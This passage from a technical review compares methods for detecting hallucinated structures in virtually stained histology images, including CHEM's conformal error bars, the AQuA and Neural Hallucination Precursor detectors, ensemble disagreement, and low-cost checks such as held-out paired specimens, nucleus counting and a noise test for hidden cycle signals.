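HalluGen was built for image restoration, and its distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic errors applies only partly to translation. The source image takes the place of the measurement, but no known operation A turns a HER2 stain back into H&E. The nearest substitute is the return generator F, and comparing F(G(x)) with x gives the cycle error again, which a hidden signal can keep low. The method of planting known errors is easier to transfer. A developer with aligned pairs could add or remove nuclei in real target images and train a detector to find the changes, given the source and the altered image.

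### CHEM and error bars for image features

CHEM also comes from image restoration, but it does not require A. It describes each image with wavelets or shearlets, small wave-like patterns that capture detail at different positions, sizes and directions. It then estimates how much each feature of the output usually differs from the truth.

To find out, Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues use conformal prediction, a way of calibrating error bars on examples with known answers. With 99 calibration pairs and a target of 90% coverage, the simplest version sorts the 99 errors for a feature and takes the 90th smallest as the radius R of its interval. If new images come from the same population, the true value falls inside the interval at least 90% of the time, whatever the shape of the distribution. CHEM's score for feature j is the distance by which the truth falls outside:

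$$H_j = \min\big\{\max(|\hat{g}_j - \hat{y}_j| - R_j,\ 0),\ \theta\big\}$$

where ĝ_j and ŷ_j are the feature's strengths in the output and the true image, and θ limits the influence of any one feature. If the output has 0.9, the truth is 0.2 and the radius is 0.4, the score is 0.3. Averaging over features and test images gives a score for the network, and the individual values show where it is prone to hallucinate.

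Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues tested CHEM on sharpening galaxy images and enlarging ordinary photographs. They found a trade-off between accuracy and hallucination, though networks of similar accuracy could hallucinate to different degrees. They also proved a limit on the sampling error. With 95% probability, the measured score lies within 0.14θ of its true average for 100 test images and within 0.043θ for 1,000.

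The calculation isn't specific to restoration, so a developer could apply it to virtual stains if aligned pairs are available. Neighbouring sections would be unsuitable because their misalignment would widen every interval. The score requires the true image, so developers can use it to assess a network before use but not to check a new patient's scan. Computing the intervals requires the true image only during calibration.

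CHEM can miss the phantoms that a network produces most often. Suppose a generator adds a bright spot in the same place in 30% of images. At 90% coverage, at most 10% of images may fall outside the interval, so the interval must be wide enough to include at least two-thirds of the phantoms, which then score zero. The wide interval would still be a warning, but a user who looked only at the score would miss it.

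### Detectors for virtual stains

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) designed AQuA for image translation from the start, in Aydogan Ozcan's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. *Autonomous Quality and Hallucination Assessment for Virtual Tissue Staining and Digital Pathology* describes the method. One network turns autofluorescence images of unstained tissue into virtual H&E, and another turns H&E back into autofluorescence. AQuA runs each image through both networks five times so that small errors build up. A classifier with several voting outputs then examines the whole sequence, without needing a real stain of the tissue.

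AQuA separated acceptable from unacceptable stains with 99.8% accuracy on about 2,100 kidney images from new patients, and with 97.8% accuracy on about 2,400 lung images. Pixel error and PSNR could not separate the same groups, even with the real stain for comparison. Three pathologists, working without the real stain, accepted some kidney images that were missing several nuclei. AQuA rejected those images.

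These figures depend on how Huang and colleagues defined an unacceptable image. They saved the staining network at different stages of training, and labelled every image from an early stage as bad and every image from a late stage as good. The 99.8% therefore measures how well AQuA recognises images from a poorly trained network. In *Hallucination Detection in Virtually-Stained Histology* (2024), Oh, Falahkheirkhah and colleagues object that well-trained networks hallucinate too. AQuA's labels count images with such hallucinations as good. In the comparison with pathologists, AQuA accepted all 66 kidney images from well-trained networks, so the test cannot show whether it would find an isolated phantom in one of them.

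AQuA recognised a type of failure absent from its training, in networks that had memorised a small set of images. But it accepted a lung image that the pathologists rejected, probably because its training set contained few images so full of red blood cells. A CycleGAN already has a return generator that could run AQuA's cycles, but the two generators could use a hidden signal to reproduce the same image each round without errors building up, so a separately trained return network would be safer.

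Oh and colleagues' own detector, Neural Hallucination Precursor, needs no return network. It measures how far the generator's internal features during a translation are from features stored during successful translations. The stored features come from a calibration set with real stains, after the method discards the worst results. Oh and colleagues found that hallucinations were not always easier to detect in networks that produced fewer of them. By default, they define a hallucination by low PSNR, multi-scale SSIM or LPIPS similarity over a whole patch, so a translation with a small phantom may count as successful.

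Siddiqui and colleagues instead trained ten copies of each selected network from different random starting points and measured how much the outputs varied at each pixel. This test suits a loss with many perfect solutions, since the copies may settle on different ones. But ten copies with the same bias can all produce the same phantom. The diffusion model's outputs usually varied least between copies, although its collagen error was the highest of the six selected networks.

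For the GANs, disagreement correlated with error across image tiles (0.50 to 0.66), but this was only the cycle error. Within a tile, disagreement did not reliably show where the error was.

### Checks that need few resources

Testing the network on a small set of paired images held out of training is the most informative check. The set should include specimens with the disease, which can reveal omitted structures, and specimens without it, which can reveal phantoms. For HER2, *Leveraging Adversarial Learning for Pathological Fidelity in Virtual Staining* (2025) recommends the aligned pairs of HER2match and argues that SSIM and PSNR do not accurately represent the quality of a virtual stain. Looking at the worst patch of each image is more useful than averaging over all the patches.

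The number of specimens limits what a clean result can prove. If n independent specimens show no phantom, the true rate could still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

with 95% confidence. That is 45% for five specimens, 9.5% for 30 and 1% for 300. Cutting one slide into a thousand tiles does not help much, because tiles from the same patient are not independent.

The user should also count the structure that matters, as Wu and colleagues did with false tumours in the StegoGAN benchmark. Nuclei are visible in many types of source image, so the same person or a suitable program can mark them before and after translation. The marks should be matched by position, because if a network removes 10 of 100 nuclei and adds 10 false ones elsewhere, the total is still 100 despite 20 errors. Running the counting program on real pairs first shows how many errors come from the program itself.

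When only the target shows the structure clearly, the user has to compare the output with a real stain of the same specimen. If the sections are not aligned, the user can still compare a total such as the collagen share, but this does not show whether the collagen is in the right place. For diagnostic use, the user can compare the diagnoses themselves, as in the mammography study by Perre and colleagues.

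If a network has a return generator, F, the user can also run the noise test that Chu and colleagues introduced. The user adds faint noise, about three brightness levels and independent from pixel to pixel, to a translated image and runs F with and without it. If the noise ruins an otherwise accurate reconstruction, F relies on a hidden signal. The image may still contain phantoms if the reconstruction stays accurate, because F can undo some additions without such a signal.
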